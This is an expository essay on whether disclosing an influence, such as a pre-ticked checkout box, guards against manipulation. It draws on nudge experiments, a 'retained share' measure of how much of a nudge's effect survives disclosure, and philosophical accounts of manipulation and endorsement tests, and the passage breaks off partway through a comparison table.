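# Disclosure of influence as a safeguard against manipulation

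## What disclosure is meant to achieve

Disclosure of influence means telling people something about an attempt to affect what they think or do, such as who is behind it, what it aims at or how it works. Advertisers label paid posts, and some companies tell customers when they are chatting with a machine. People often ask for such disclosure because they believe that manipulation works by staying hidden, so that knowing about an influence gives some protection from it. Philosophers dispute this belief, psychologists have tested parts of it, and lawmakers have relied on it.

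When someone buys a washing machine online, the box beside "Recycle my old appliance, £15" on the payment page may already be ticked. The buyer can untick it with one click, but many buyers don't, so more of them pay for recycling than would have if the box had started empty. The shop has influenced them by setting the default, which is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word in 2008, mostly had helpful nudges in mind, such as defaults that get people to save for retirement, but the definition also covers a tick that helps only the shop.

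*Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) studied American campaign websites that added pre-checked boxes before the 2020 election. Unless donors unchecked the box, their donation repeated every week. The paper estimates that the boxes raised donations by over $43 million and requests for refunds by almost $3 million.

### What there is to disclose

If the shop agrees to print a line beside its box, it still has to decide what the line should tell the buyer. Researchers have meant quite different things by a "transparent" nudge. In *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the experiments, Michaelsen (2024) notes that it can mean that choosers notice the nudge, or that they understand its purpose, the reason for that purpose, who is behind it, why that party preferred a nudge to some other measure, or what psychological mechanism it triggers. The six-part division below is a working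 classification. Its parts overlap slightly, and the number six has no special significance. The wording on the right is invented.

| What the buyer learns | A line the shop could print beside the box |
|---|---|
| Source (identity disclosure) | "Our sales team designed this page." |
| Presence of an influence | "We have ticked this box for you." |
| Intent (intent disclosure) | "We want you to buy the recycling service." |
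| Mechanism (mechanism disclosure) | "People tend to leave a ticked box as they find it." |
| Selection: why this technique for this person | "You skipped the options on your last two visits, so we ticked the box in advance." |
| Size of the effect | "With the box ticked, 30 buyers in 100 pay for recycling. With it empty, 10 do." |

A buyer can learn one of these facts without learning the others. A customer may learn from a chatbot's label that the source is an AI, but not what the company wants the customer to buy. People can also overlook an influence that is visible on the screen, such as a pre-ticked box. In two experiments that Michaelsen reviews, about a third of participants noticed that an option had been preselected, and a notice pointing this out raised the figure only to almost 60%.

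Intent includes both the behaviour that the influencer wants and the reason for wanting it. In *Ethical defaults*, Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019) disclosed these to separate groups of participants and told another group how defaults affect behaviour in general. Participants rated the message about purpose as the strongest argument for going along with the default. This complicates the hope that disclosing intent will provide neutral information. "We ticked this because recycling keeps old machines out of landfill" discloses a purpose and also gives people a reason to accept the default.

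A different problem with mechanism disclosure is that the influencer may not know the mechanism. *Framing the Default* sets out three explanations of why people stick with defaults: switching takes effort, people read the default as a recommendation, and people tend to keep things as they are. An honest shop would have to find out which of these explained its own customers' behavior, and it could well be all three. The line in the table is true on any of these explanations, but it gives the buyer little useful information.

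Selection needs disclosing only when a page changes with the visitor, since a printed form is the same for everyone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe websites and apps that use data about the user to rearrange themselves in real time, and that keep learning during use. They think that merely telling people they are targets will not neutralise manipulation. People would need to know who is manipulating them, with which strategies, and why. The three also doubt that an ordinary notice can convey all this, since a short one leaves out relevant facts and a thorough one overwhelms the reader.

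Michaelsen's list omits the size of the effect, which is perhaps where the two sides' knowledge differs most. Nobody can tell the size from the page alone, because estimating it requires comparing what people do with and without the influence. Posner and colleagues could estimate it for the donation boxes because different campaigns added them at different times. A busy shop can estimate its own effect by showing half its visitors an unchecked box for a while, but its customers have no way to make that comparison.

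### Three jobs for one notice

People who call for disclosure want different things from it. Michaelsen sorts the worries about hidden nudges into ethical ones about manipulation and autonomy, political ones about citizens' ability to scrutinise their government, and practical ones about whether nudges still work on people who know about them. Disclosure might address these worries, respectively, by stopping an influence from counting as manipulation, making the influencer accountable, or weakening the influence.

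There are two familiar reasons to expect disclosure to weaken an influence. It may give people persuasion knowledge, which means they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, and by what tactics, and can allow for it. It may also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom to choose seems to be under pressure. The philosopher Luc Bovens had this kind of effect in mind when he argued in 2009 that nudges work best in the dark. Weakening is a disadvantage to the nudger, but it may be the whole purpose of disclosure for a person who needs protection.

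The recycling box shows that these jobs come apart. Suppose the shop prints the lines about presence, intent and mechanism, and a buyer reads them, shrugs and leaves the tick where it is. On the hidden-influence account, which holds that an influence is manipulative only if its target is unaware of it, the shop has not manipulated this buyer. The influence is as strong as ever. (Disclosed defaults do often keep working.)

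Now suppose the shop prints only a vague notice at the top of the page: "Some options on this page are preselected." A few wary buyers look for the tick and remove it, so sales of recycling fall. The buyers who still pay for recycling don't know which option the shop ticked or why. The notice has weakened the influence, but it doesn't clear the shop of manipulating these buyers.

Disclosure can make a shop accountable even if the buyer learns nothing from it. The shop could report its pre-ticked boxes in a public register that no customer ever opens, and a regulator or a journalist could act on the report. Michaelsen points out that governments can likewise disclose their general use of nudges in public records, which leaves open whether people can spot a particular nudge, or they can tell people at the moment of choice. A register leaves the buyer at the checkout as exposed to the pre-ticked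 boxes as before. A full notice at the checkout would inform the buyer, but in a country with no regulator and no right to a refund, it would not make the shop answerable to anyone.

Regulators can hold a company accountable even when its customers are unaware of what it did. In June 2026, for example, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, fined the retailer Marks Electrical £720,000. The company's website had automatically opted customers into paying to have old appliances removed, new ones unwrapped, or both. The regulator also ordered refunds of around £600,000 to nearly 40,000 customers, about £15 each. The refunds are automatic, so even customers who never noticed the charge get their money back.

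Under the British government's guidance for traders, *Getting consent for additional charges when selling online* (2025), a business must explain an optional charge clearly and get the customer's express consent to it. A customer who leaves a pre-ticked box alone has not given that consent, however clearly the page explains the charge. The guidance allows an empty box marked "Add gift wrapping for £3", or a question that the customer must answer yes or no. For this one technique, the law requires the trader to remove the influence, whereas a disclosure rule would require the trader to describe it.

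Which facts are worth disclosing depends on the purpose of the disclosure. Michaelsen proposes that, to counter manipulation, disclosure must at least tell choosers that a nudge is present and what it aims to achieve. He observes that some well-known experiments disclosed too little for their results to bear on manipulation. A regulator would probably care more about the source of the influence and the size of its effect. If the goal is to weaken an influence, the disclosure should include whatever makes people resist it, which only measurement can determine.

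### The retained share

A convenient measure is the retained share: the effect of an influence when disclosed, divided by its effect when undisclosed. Suppose that 10 buyers in 100 pay for recycling when the box starts empty, 30 when the shop ticks it, and 26 when the shop ticks it and adds a notice. The undisclosed default moves 20 people in 100 and the disclosed default moves 16, so the retained share is 16/20, or 0.8. As a formula:

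retained share = (disclosed − baseline) / (undisclosed − baseline)

A value of 1 means that disclosure did not change the influence's effect, and 0 means that disclosure eliminated it. Values above 1 mean that more people went along with the influence after disclosure. A negative value means that disclosure pushed compliance below the baseline, as strong reactance might.

The retained share depends heavily on the baseline. Without a baseline, the drop from 30 buyers to 26 looks like a loss of 13%, when the default has lost a fifth of its effect. If 25 people in 100 would have ticked an empty box anyway, the same 30 and 26 give a retained share of 1/5, or 0.2, and the notice has removed most of the influence. It is also not obvious which baseline is right. An empty box is itself a default, in favour of not buying. A page that makes everyone click "yes" or "no" has no default, and if 18 people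 in 100 clicked "yes" there, the retained share would be 8/12, or about 0.67.

Many experiments compare a disclosed nudge with an undisclosed one but have no baseline group that receives no nudge. In one vaccination study that Michaelsen reviews, disclosure made no difference to several nudges, but those nudges had not raised people's intention to get vaccinated, so disclosure had no effect to weaken. Omitting the baseline can also change a conclusion. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones. When the analysis included only studies with a no-nudge condition, that difference was no longer statistically significant.

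A non-significant difference is easy to misread as evidence that disclosure had no effect. In the experiment by Paunov and colleagues, people paid for a five-minute study could choose how long a study to take, and the researchers preselected an option a little longer than five minutes. With nothing preselected, 22.2% chose that option. This rose to 49.1% with the default, and to 60.4% with the default and a notice about how defaults affect behaviour. The difference between the last two figures was not significant (p = .239), and the researchers concluded that the notice neither helped nor harmed compliance. But the point estimate of the retained share, the default's effect with the notice divided by its effect without it, is 38.2/26.9, or about 1.4. With only 108 people in the two groups together, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points lower with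 the notice to 30 points higher. That puts the retained share between about 0.7 and 2.1, before allowing for error in the baseline, so the data are compatible with anything from the notice removing a quarter of the effect to doubling it.

To show that two effects are equal for practical purposes, a researcher has to say beforehand how large a loss would matter and then collect enough data to rule out a loss of that size. In the recycling example, an experiment would need about 2,000 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 30 in 100 to 26 in 100. Most of the comparisons that Bruns and colleagues pooled involved only a few hundred people in total.

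The retained share also measures the effect of providing a notice, not of understanding it. Michaelsen cites several studies in which around half the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. If half the buyers take in the shop's notice and half ignore it, an overall share of 0.8 may mean a share of 0.6 among the buyers who understood it. The wording of a notice can also influence people. Some experimenters' notices told participants that going along with the default would help the research, and in those studies a share above 1 may reflect that appeal more than any effect of openness.

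All of these figures describe a fixed influence. The pre-ticked box is the same technique before and after the notice goes up. An optimizer is a person, firm or AI system that searches for the way of influencing people that best achieves its goal. Under a disclosure rule, it can search for techniques that work well with the notice attached. If notices cut the retained share of pre-ticked boxes to 0.2, an optimizer would have good reason to drop the boxes, and a regulator could infer very little from the 0.2 about the optimizer's next technique.

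## Is manipulation always hidden?

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow remarked that persuasion and coercion both seem to be open attempts to influence people, while manipulation seems more mysterious. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), treats the remark as an early sign of the view that manipulation is hidden influence. But Rudinow's finished definition covers influence by deception or by playing on someone's supposed weakness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026). People often know their own weaknesses, so playing on one doesn't require secrecy.

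The political theorists Robert Goodin and Alan Ware treated concealment as essential to manipulation. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Goodin says that one person manipulates another by deceptively influencing them to act against their "putative will", roughly what they would presumably want. One of his examples is the renaming of the American War Department as the Department of Defense. Defense implies a threat, so people who adopt the new name also accept, perhaps without noticing, that somebody is threatening the country. Ware, writing in 1981, required that the target either not know or not understand how the manipulator affects their choices. To rule out manipulation on Ware's account, disclosure would have to make the target understand the influence as well as know about it. A buyer might learn that the shop ticked a box for them, for example, but not understand that this changes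 what people buy.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential recent version of the view that manipulation is always hidden. It defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". This covers cases where the person isn't consciously aware of what is affecting their beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour, and cases where the influencer keeps them from finding out by upsetting assumptions that people can normally rely on.

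Susser and colleagues add that the influencer must intend the influence to stay hidden, and that the influence must succeed. They include intent because people expect hidden causes to affect what they do, but don't expect somebody to be meddling on purpose. (This condition is hard to apply to software that finds effective techniques by trial and error, since nobody may have intended it to hide anything.) To explain why the influence must succeed, they compare lying with deceiving. A person can lie just by asserting a falsehood, but to deceive someone, they have to get that person to believe it. In the same way, nobody has manipulated you until a hidden influence has affected your decision.

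Manipulators often target particular people and exploit their vulnerabilities, but Susser and colleagues treat these only as means of imposing a hidden influence. A hidden influence aimed at nobody in particular still counts as manipulation, though targeting makes it more effective and so more worrying. Manipulation doesn't have to involve irrationality either. Susser and colleagues borrow the philosopher Allen Wood's idea that manipulation disrupts ways of choosing that a person would critically endorse, but they replace his focus on rationality with a focus on awareness.

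### The martini cases

The argument for this account relies largely on two short stories. In the first, you love martinis but really shouldn't drink. Your friends know this, but they don't want to feel like lushes, so they keep putting fine martinis in front of you until you drink one. Susser and colleagues think your friends haven't manipulated you. If you couldn't resist, they coerced you with an irresistible incentive, and if you could have, you acted on a bad reason. Either way, you knew what they were doing, and the decision was yours.

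In the other story, different friends hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, which you agree is a bad idea. They know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will probably see them. You read the articles, unaware of your friends' plan, and decide not to drink. According to Susser and colleagues, these friends did manipulate you, even though you consider your new decision better.

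They use the stories against Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which explains manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. They argue that the martini friends make your desires worse without manipulating you, while the calorie friends manipulate you but improve your decision. They conclude that secrecy must be what matters.

The stories differ in both secrecy and the direction of the influence, so it helps to consider the other two combinations. If the martini friends had secretly paid the barman to keep serving perfect martinis at the next table, most people would probably call that manipulation. If the calorie friends had sent you the articles with the message "We're hoping these will put you off drinking tonight", hardly anyone would. Both variations support the hidden-influence account. The original verdicts are shakier,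 because plenty of people would call the original martini scheme manipulative, and some would say that sending the articles quietly was tactful.

One line of intent disclosure would be enough to fix the calorie case. You already know who posted the articles and what they say, so the only thing missing is why your friends posted them.

### From hiddenness to disclosure

It is a short step from the hidden-influence account to an argument for disclosure:

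1. An influence manipulates a person only if the person is unaware of it.
2. Disclosing an influence makes the person aware of it.
3. An influence that a person is aware of becomes part of that person's own deliberation.
4. So disclosing an influence ends the manipulation.

This argument is a reconstruction. Susser and colleagues hold the first and third premises, but they would be wary of the second because they have doubts about ordinary notices.

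The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. If manipulation requires unawareness by definition, an influence stops counting as manipulation once the person is aware of it, though the influence itself may continue. Premise 3, that a person who knows about an influence is back in charge of the decision, is meant to explain why this change of label matters.

Susser and colleagues defend premise 3 partly on conceptual grounds. Once you know that someone is trying to get you to do something, you can weigh that fact, guard against the attempt and mention it when you explain your choice to yourself. That seems right as a claim about what people can do. Whether people actually do these things, and whether doing them changes what moves them to act, are empirical questions. The buyer who reads the shop's notice about recycling and shrugs may just be tired and want to finish. In that case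 he has the relevant facts but doesn't consider them, because he isn't deliberating. Only experiments can show how common such buyers are.

An obvious weakness of Premise 2 is that people overlook notices. Susser and colleagues have defined hidden influence in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about a buyer who scrolls past a clear notice. On the definition above, from their longer article, an influence is hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it, so the shop may still have manipulated this buyer if it meant the influence to go unnoticed. In their shorter paper of the same year, which Klenk quotes, a hidden influence must also be one that the person couldn't easily discover by trying. A clear notice makes discovery easy, so by that definition the shop hasn't manipulated the buyer. A regulator using the longer article's definition would have to find out what customers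 take in. Under the shorter paper's definition, it might be enough to check that customers can find the notice and understand it.

### What has to be exposed

Premise 2 also fails to specify what the person has to be aware of. Sunstein uses this problem to argue against treating hiddenness as the defining feature of manipulation. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also disclose the psychological mechanisms that make them effective. If it must, then a great deal of ordinary communication is manipulative. If not, someone has to specify which facts an honest influencer may leave out.

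Susser and colleagues reply that nobody can trace every influence on their choices, so people rely on reasonable assumptions. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can roughly work out that health officials want people to smoke less and are using both information and disgust to persuade them. An influence is hidden when reasonable assumptions like these about it are wrong. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that people would give up smoking and drink more, the influence would have been hidden and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

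The reply is a good one, and it affects which kinds of disclosure matter. In the alcohol-lobby story, the pictures are the same and presumably disgust smokers just as much. The public is wrong only about who is behind the warnings and what they are for. Identity and intent disclosure would correct that mistake, but explaining how disgust works would not. Mechanism disclosure is necessary only if people's rough idea of the mechanism is badly wrong.

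The purpose of a statement can be hidden even when the statement is true and relevant. Minnesota once told its citizens that 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes, to get the remaining 10% to pay. Thaler and Sunstein cite the case with approval. Susser and colleagues think it may have been manipulative, depending on how the state presented the figure, because readers may not have realised that the figure was meant to pressure them. They contrast it with a nutrition label, whose purpose everyone understands. If they are right, a disclosure can itself be a hidden influence.

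The appeal to assumptions has an odder consequence. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, considers a man who wears cologne on a date. Todd suggests that his companion can't complain of manipulation, because people who go on dates know, or should know, that the other person may use such tactics. By the same reasoning, if everyone comes to assume that checkout pages are full of tricks to sell extras, a new trick of the usual kind is no longer hidden, because it contradicts nobody's assumptions. This is so even though no shop has disclosed anything, and a company could bring it about just by using such tricks openly for long enough.

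Susser and colleagues' verdicts on Uber fit this pattern. They judge that the company manipulated drivers with maps that mixed current and predicted demand, because drivers couldn't tell which they were looking at. Another feature lined up each driver's next ride before the current one had ended, which exploited people's need for time to make decisions. They think this was not obviously manipulative, because drivers probably understood what was happening, though it might have been wrong in other ways.

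### Influence in the open

Several philosophers reject premise 1 outright, usually by describing people who know exactly what someone is doing to them. In a case from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels extremely guilty and cancels. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an earlier draft by Barnhill, observes that Janice "might be lucidly aware" of what her father is doing and how. The draft's version was a less clear counterexample because Mike really wanted Janice to save her money but talked only about danger, so his motive was hidden. In the published version his fear is sincere, and the guilt trip still looks manipulative.

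Moti Gorin describes two colleagues competing for a promotion. One is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. After a stressful event she starts drinking, her work suffers, and he gets the job.

Klenk adds an online case about Zaire, a marketer and expert on behavioural targeting. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She hadn't planned to have children, she knows why the advertisements have appeared, and she tries to ignore them. Even so, she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk finds it especially pernicious that the advertisements work on someone who understands them so well. He quotes Wood, who similarly finds it more appalling than reassuring that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them.

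Susser and colleagues give the same answer to the guilt trip and the relapse as to the martini parade. They say the influence is coercion if the person can't resist it, and that she has acted on bad reasons if she can resist but doesn't.

Coercion is a poor description of the relapse. According to Susser and colleagues, a coercer leaves someone with only one acceptable option but doesn't interfere with their judgement. A person with a gun to their head understands why they should hand over the money. The recovering alcoholic has the acceptable option of refusing the drink, and she may know all along that it is the better one, but she has difficulty acting on what she knows. Her rival has worked on her capacity to choose, which is closer to Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation than to their account of coercion.

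The appeal to bad reasons fits the guilt trip better, but Barnhill's companion case shows that it is incomplete. In that case, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should give it back. She feels very guilty and returns the money. Barnhill judges, plausibly, that this isn't manipulation. Mike is equally open in both cases, so something other than secrecy must explain why only one seems manipulative. A defender of the hidden-influence account can insist that neither is, and that people use the word loosely when they complain of guilt trips. The disagreement is then largely about a word, and winning it wouldn't help the case for disclosure much. In the guilt-trip case, Janice would still have given up her trip because of pressure she fully understood, and there would still be nothing useful to disclose to her.

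Zaire's case is harder for the defender. The defender could reply that something is still hidden from her, because although she knows how targeting works in general, she can't feel a particular advertisement acting on her or tell how much of her doubt it caused. That may well be true, but if an expert's knowledge of the source, the aim and the technique doesn't amount to awareness, no notice written for ordinary customers will produce awareness either. The defender would then keep premise 1 only by giving up premise 2. This reply also conflicts with the reply to Sunstein, which says that smokers need only a rough idea of why the warnings are there and how they work, since Zaire knows far more than that about targeting.

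Klenk fairly presents a reason to keep the hiddenness condition despite such cases. If manipulation is open and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if the target goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring secrecy distinguishes manipulation from both unobjectionable influence and coercion. This is an advantage of the hidden-influence account, though a rival account could draw the same distinctions in another way.

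A compromise is to require only that the intention be hidden. Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. Gregory Whitfield argues that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. Such an account would suit disclosure rules, because a truthful statement of intent would remove what makes the influence manipulative. But it has trouble with some familiar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants, but many people would still call the nagging manipulative.

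### If the victim happens to find out

Klenk also objects that if an influence has to stay hidden to be manipulative, then whether someone has manipulated you depends on what you notice. He imagines a car salesperson who works on a buyer's pride by saying, in effect, "Imagine what your colleagues would think if they saw you in that car." If the buyer sees through this, the hidden-influence account implies that there was no manipulation, even though the same pitch would have counted as manipulation with a less alert customer. The same would be true if the buyer saw through it only by luck, for example after overhearing the salesperson practise the line in the car park.

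Klenk thinks this is a mistake, since whether someone manipulates should depend on what they do and not on how the target reacts. He also worries that if targets can prevent manipulation by spotting it, those who fail to spot it will seem partly at fault, and governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators. Disclosure rules raise much the same worry, because once the shop has printed its notice, it can treat a buyer who still pays for unwanted recycling as careless.

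The point about luck is less damaging than it first appears. The same thing happens with deception. If you don't believe a liar, the liar has still lied but hasn't deceived you, and nobody finds this puzzling. Susser and colleagues make a similar distinction for manipulation. They also define manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a hidden influence succeeded. The salesperson engaged in a manipulative practice whether or not this buyer fell for it. Klenk is sympathetic to a similar distinction, between manipulative and manipulated behaviour, but argues that defenders of hiddenness can't use it because their account is about what manipulators do. That seems too quick, since Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulative practices already makes this kind of distinction.

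Defenders could instead claim only that manipulation is an attempt at hidden influence. As Klenk says, this would deal with the problem of luck and take the blame off the victim. But Susser and colleagues don't hold this view, since they require the attempt to succeed, and it wouldn't help with guilt trips, where nobody tries to hide anything.

If manipulation requires an attempt to hide the influence, whether or not the attempt succeeds, it matters who discloses it. A journalist who exposes a shop's pre-ticked boxes may cause the shop's attempt to fail, but the shop still made it. A shop that plainly explains its own boxes isn't attempting to hide them. A shop that prints a legally required notice in pale grey type below the payment button has disclosed the influence but is still trying to hide it.

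### Disclosure on rival accounts

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, while disregarding whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be to do so. On this account, a shop acts manipulatively if it ticks the recycling box because this increases sales, and would have done so whether or not buyers learned anything from the tick about the merits of recycling. Adding a notice doesn't change why the shop ticked the box. If the shop picks the notice's wording by testing which version loses the fewest sales, the notice is a second piece of careless influence. Disclosure would make a difference only if the shop chose it because it helps buyers see whether they have reason to pay.

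The obvious objection is that this makes much ordinary selling manipulative, along with many well-meant nudges. Klenk accepts this but responds that manipulation isn't always wrong. Someone applying his account would have to find out why a company chose a technique, and records of the company's internal tests would probably be better evidence of that than anything on the checkout page.

On Noggle's 1996 account, disclosure helps to the extent that it corrects the faulty belief, desire or emotion. If a buyer takes the ticked box for impartial advice, the line "We want you to buy the recycling service" may correct that false belief. Guilt is harder to correct, since Janice can know that her guilt is out of proportion and still feel it.

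Open pressure is also a problem for this account. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. This seems manipulative, but it isn't obvious which ideal he wants her to fall short of, since giving in may be a perfectly sensible response to such a threat. In his 2025 book, Noggle now answers that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that people who give in to manipulative pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement (akrasia). The recovering alcoholic fits this description very well, but the wife fits it less easily if she really thinks it best to eat the food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

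If Noggle is right, whether disclosure helps depends on the kind of mistake the person makes. A notice can give someone with a false belief the information they lack, but someone who acts against their better judgement may already have all the information they need. They might benefit more from a cooling-off period or from not having the drink put in front of them.

Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, so disclosure can reduce it without ending it. A notice reduces it a good deal if it makes buyers stop and think, but probably not if they read it and shrug it off. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement. Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation of a kidnapper might be justified to save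 the victim. But if it is justified, they say, it would seem to have engaged the kidnapper's deliberation sufficiently, and so wouldn't be manipulation at all. The criticism is fair, though Sunstein could reply that how much deliberation a choice calls for is a separate question from whether there is a good enough reason to fall short of it.

None of these accounts is generally accepted. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the covert-influence view compellingly explains why manipulation is hostile to reason, but does not easily account for peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips, which are difficult not to notice. Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. In work from 2025, Sunstein himself doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, and he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation that would need only an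 approximate definition.

Shlomo Cohen, in a book from the same year, argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions. Influences resemble the clearest cases to different degrees, depending on features such as whether they exploit psychological vulnerabilities, have effects the target doesn't want, depart from what people would expect in the situation, or lack transparency. If Cohen is right, an honest notice makes an influence less like the clearest cases in one respect, its transparency, but the influence could still exploit a weakness and leave the buyer with something he didn't want.

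## Would you accept the influence if you knew about it?

A list of features like Cohen's leaves a lot to weigh up. An endorsement test instead asks whether a person would accept an influence if they knew about it. The test doesn't need a definition of manipulation, and it fits a common view of why manipulation is harmful. Susser and colleagues, for example, think manipulation thwarts people's capacity to make decisions they can recognise and endorse as their own. The test also gives disclosure a clear purpose, because telling people about an influence is a way to find out whether they accept it. AI developers have written versions of the test into the rules for their models.

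Philosophers have proposed several tests based on whether a person would accept an influence if they knew about it, and these tests can give different results for the same influence. Each test needs to specify who judges the influence (the person before it, the same person afterwards, or an idealised version of them), what the judge knows, how the judge learns it, what counts as acceptance, and what alternative the judge compares the influence with. Most of the tests specify only some of these.

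### Saying it in public

Kant proposed an early version of this test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. If I can't announce my plan without defeating it, or without making everybody resist it, then the plan is probably unjust. But Kant thought a plan that survives publicity may still be unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

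John Rawls's publicity condition, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires people choosing a society's basic principles to assume that everyone will know what those principles are. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein apply the idea to particular policies. They say a government shouldn't adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens, and they recommend the same rule to companies. In their version, the influencer judges its own policy by imagining how it would defend it in public, so a company may pass more easily if it isn't easily embarrassed.

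Thaler and Sunstein also object to some influences that a government has announced. Suppose a government tells voters that it will fight obesity by splicing subliminal images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, notes that Thaler and Sunstein would still object, because people could not monitor images they could not see. He asks how this differs from putting the healthy food first in a school cafeteria line, which Thaler and Sunstein approve of.

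Bovens answers that people can know about an influence at two levels. They may know that the government uses a type of influence, or they may be able to spot each instance of it. A government can announce that it uses subliminal images, but viewers can't notice any single image without special equipment. In the cafeteria, a watchful student can see that the carrots come before the cream puffs, work out why, and complain if the school has overstepped its mandate. Bovens thinks it is enough that a watchful person could do this in principle. He doesn't ask for a billboard beside the food, because he expects each nudge to work less well the more openly the school explains it. Voters who approved subliminal images could only hope that the government didn't add advertisements for itself before an election.

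Bovens wants every citizen to be able to become watchful, so that people who voted against nudging can still protect themselves. But most students will never study the layout of the food, and his condition doesn't reveal whether they would accept its influence. The condition has more to do with holding the school to account, and it may not matter much for resisting the nudge either. De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a person can easily resist a nudge even if they can't easily find out about it. For example, a student who has come for a cream puff will walk past the carrots without suspecting anything.

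### Standing by it on reflection

In Allen Wood's 2014 version of the test, manipulation typically disrupts ways of choosing that people would critically endorse if they considered the matter lucidly and without error. They would be judging how they came to choose, which may be bad even if the choice turned out well. According to Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, Wood uses "manipulation" as a purely descriptive word and leaves the moral question for later, so failing the test doesn't settle whether the influence was wrong.

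In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) argues that whether a desire is really a person's own depends on how it developed. On his conditions, as quoted by Mele (1993) in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

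In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) acknowledged two remaining difficulties. First, hypothetical tests are "notoriously problematic" because irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have done. Second, people can feel differently about a trait and about how they got it. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. A pupil who would have resisted the lessons seems to fail the 1991 test, even if she later comes to love the piano.

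By 2005, Christman was asking about the trait itself. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he says that a person isn't autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would make her disavow it. He imagines a woman who discovers that she remains devoted to her revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in question, whatever she thinks of the kidnapping itself. Similarly, people can think their upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how they turned out.

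The bar is low, since the trait passes unless she is deeply alienated from it. Deep alienation means wanting to repudiate the trait and feeling it as a constraint from outside. A person can regard part of herself with irony, or wish it were a little different, without being alienated from it in this sense. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, examines the latest version of the test, from Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. In this version, the person imagines sustained reflection under various conditions and considers whether the trait could be part of an acceptable story of her life. Quante objects that Christman wavers between alienation and deep alienation, and that excluding only deep alienation demands too little. This matters when the test is applied to everyday influence, because a buyer who is mildly annoyed by a pre-ticked box doesn't come close to repudiating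 part of himself.

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams describes a test for beliefs, especially the belief of disadvantaged people that their society treats them justly. He asks whether they would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He calls this the critical theory test, after the tradition of social criticism that inspired it. Williams saw that the answer depends on what else they believe while judging. Almost any belief will pass if they keep all their current beliefs, but if they judge by an outsider's beliefs, the result only reflects the outsider's opinion. Williams therefore starts from their current beliefs and imagines them working through a series of critical questions.

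The table shows how each test handles the five choices. Some entries are interpretations, because the philosophers didn't write with this list in mind.

| Test | Who judges | What they know | How they learn it | What counts as acceptance | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | The public, in imagination | The maxim | An announcement | The plan survives without general resistance | Not stated |
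| Thaler and Sunstein | The influencer, imagining a public defence | The policy and the case for it | Thinking the defence through | Being able and willing to defend it | Not stated |
| Bovens | Voters for the type, any watchful person for each instance | What is in use, and what it is for | An announcement, then their own observation | A mandate that nobody finds the government exceeding | Not stated |
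| Wood | The person, idealised | The relevant facts, without error | Lucid reflection | Critically endorsing the way of choosing | Other ways of choosing, by implication |
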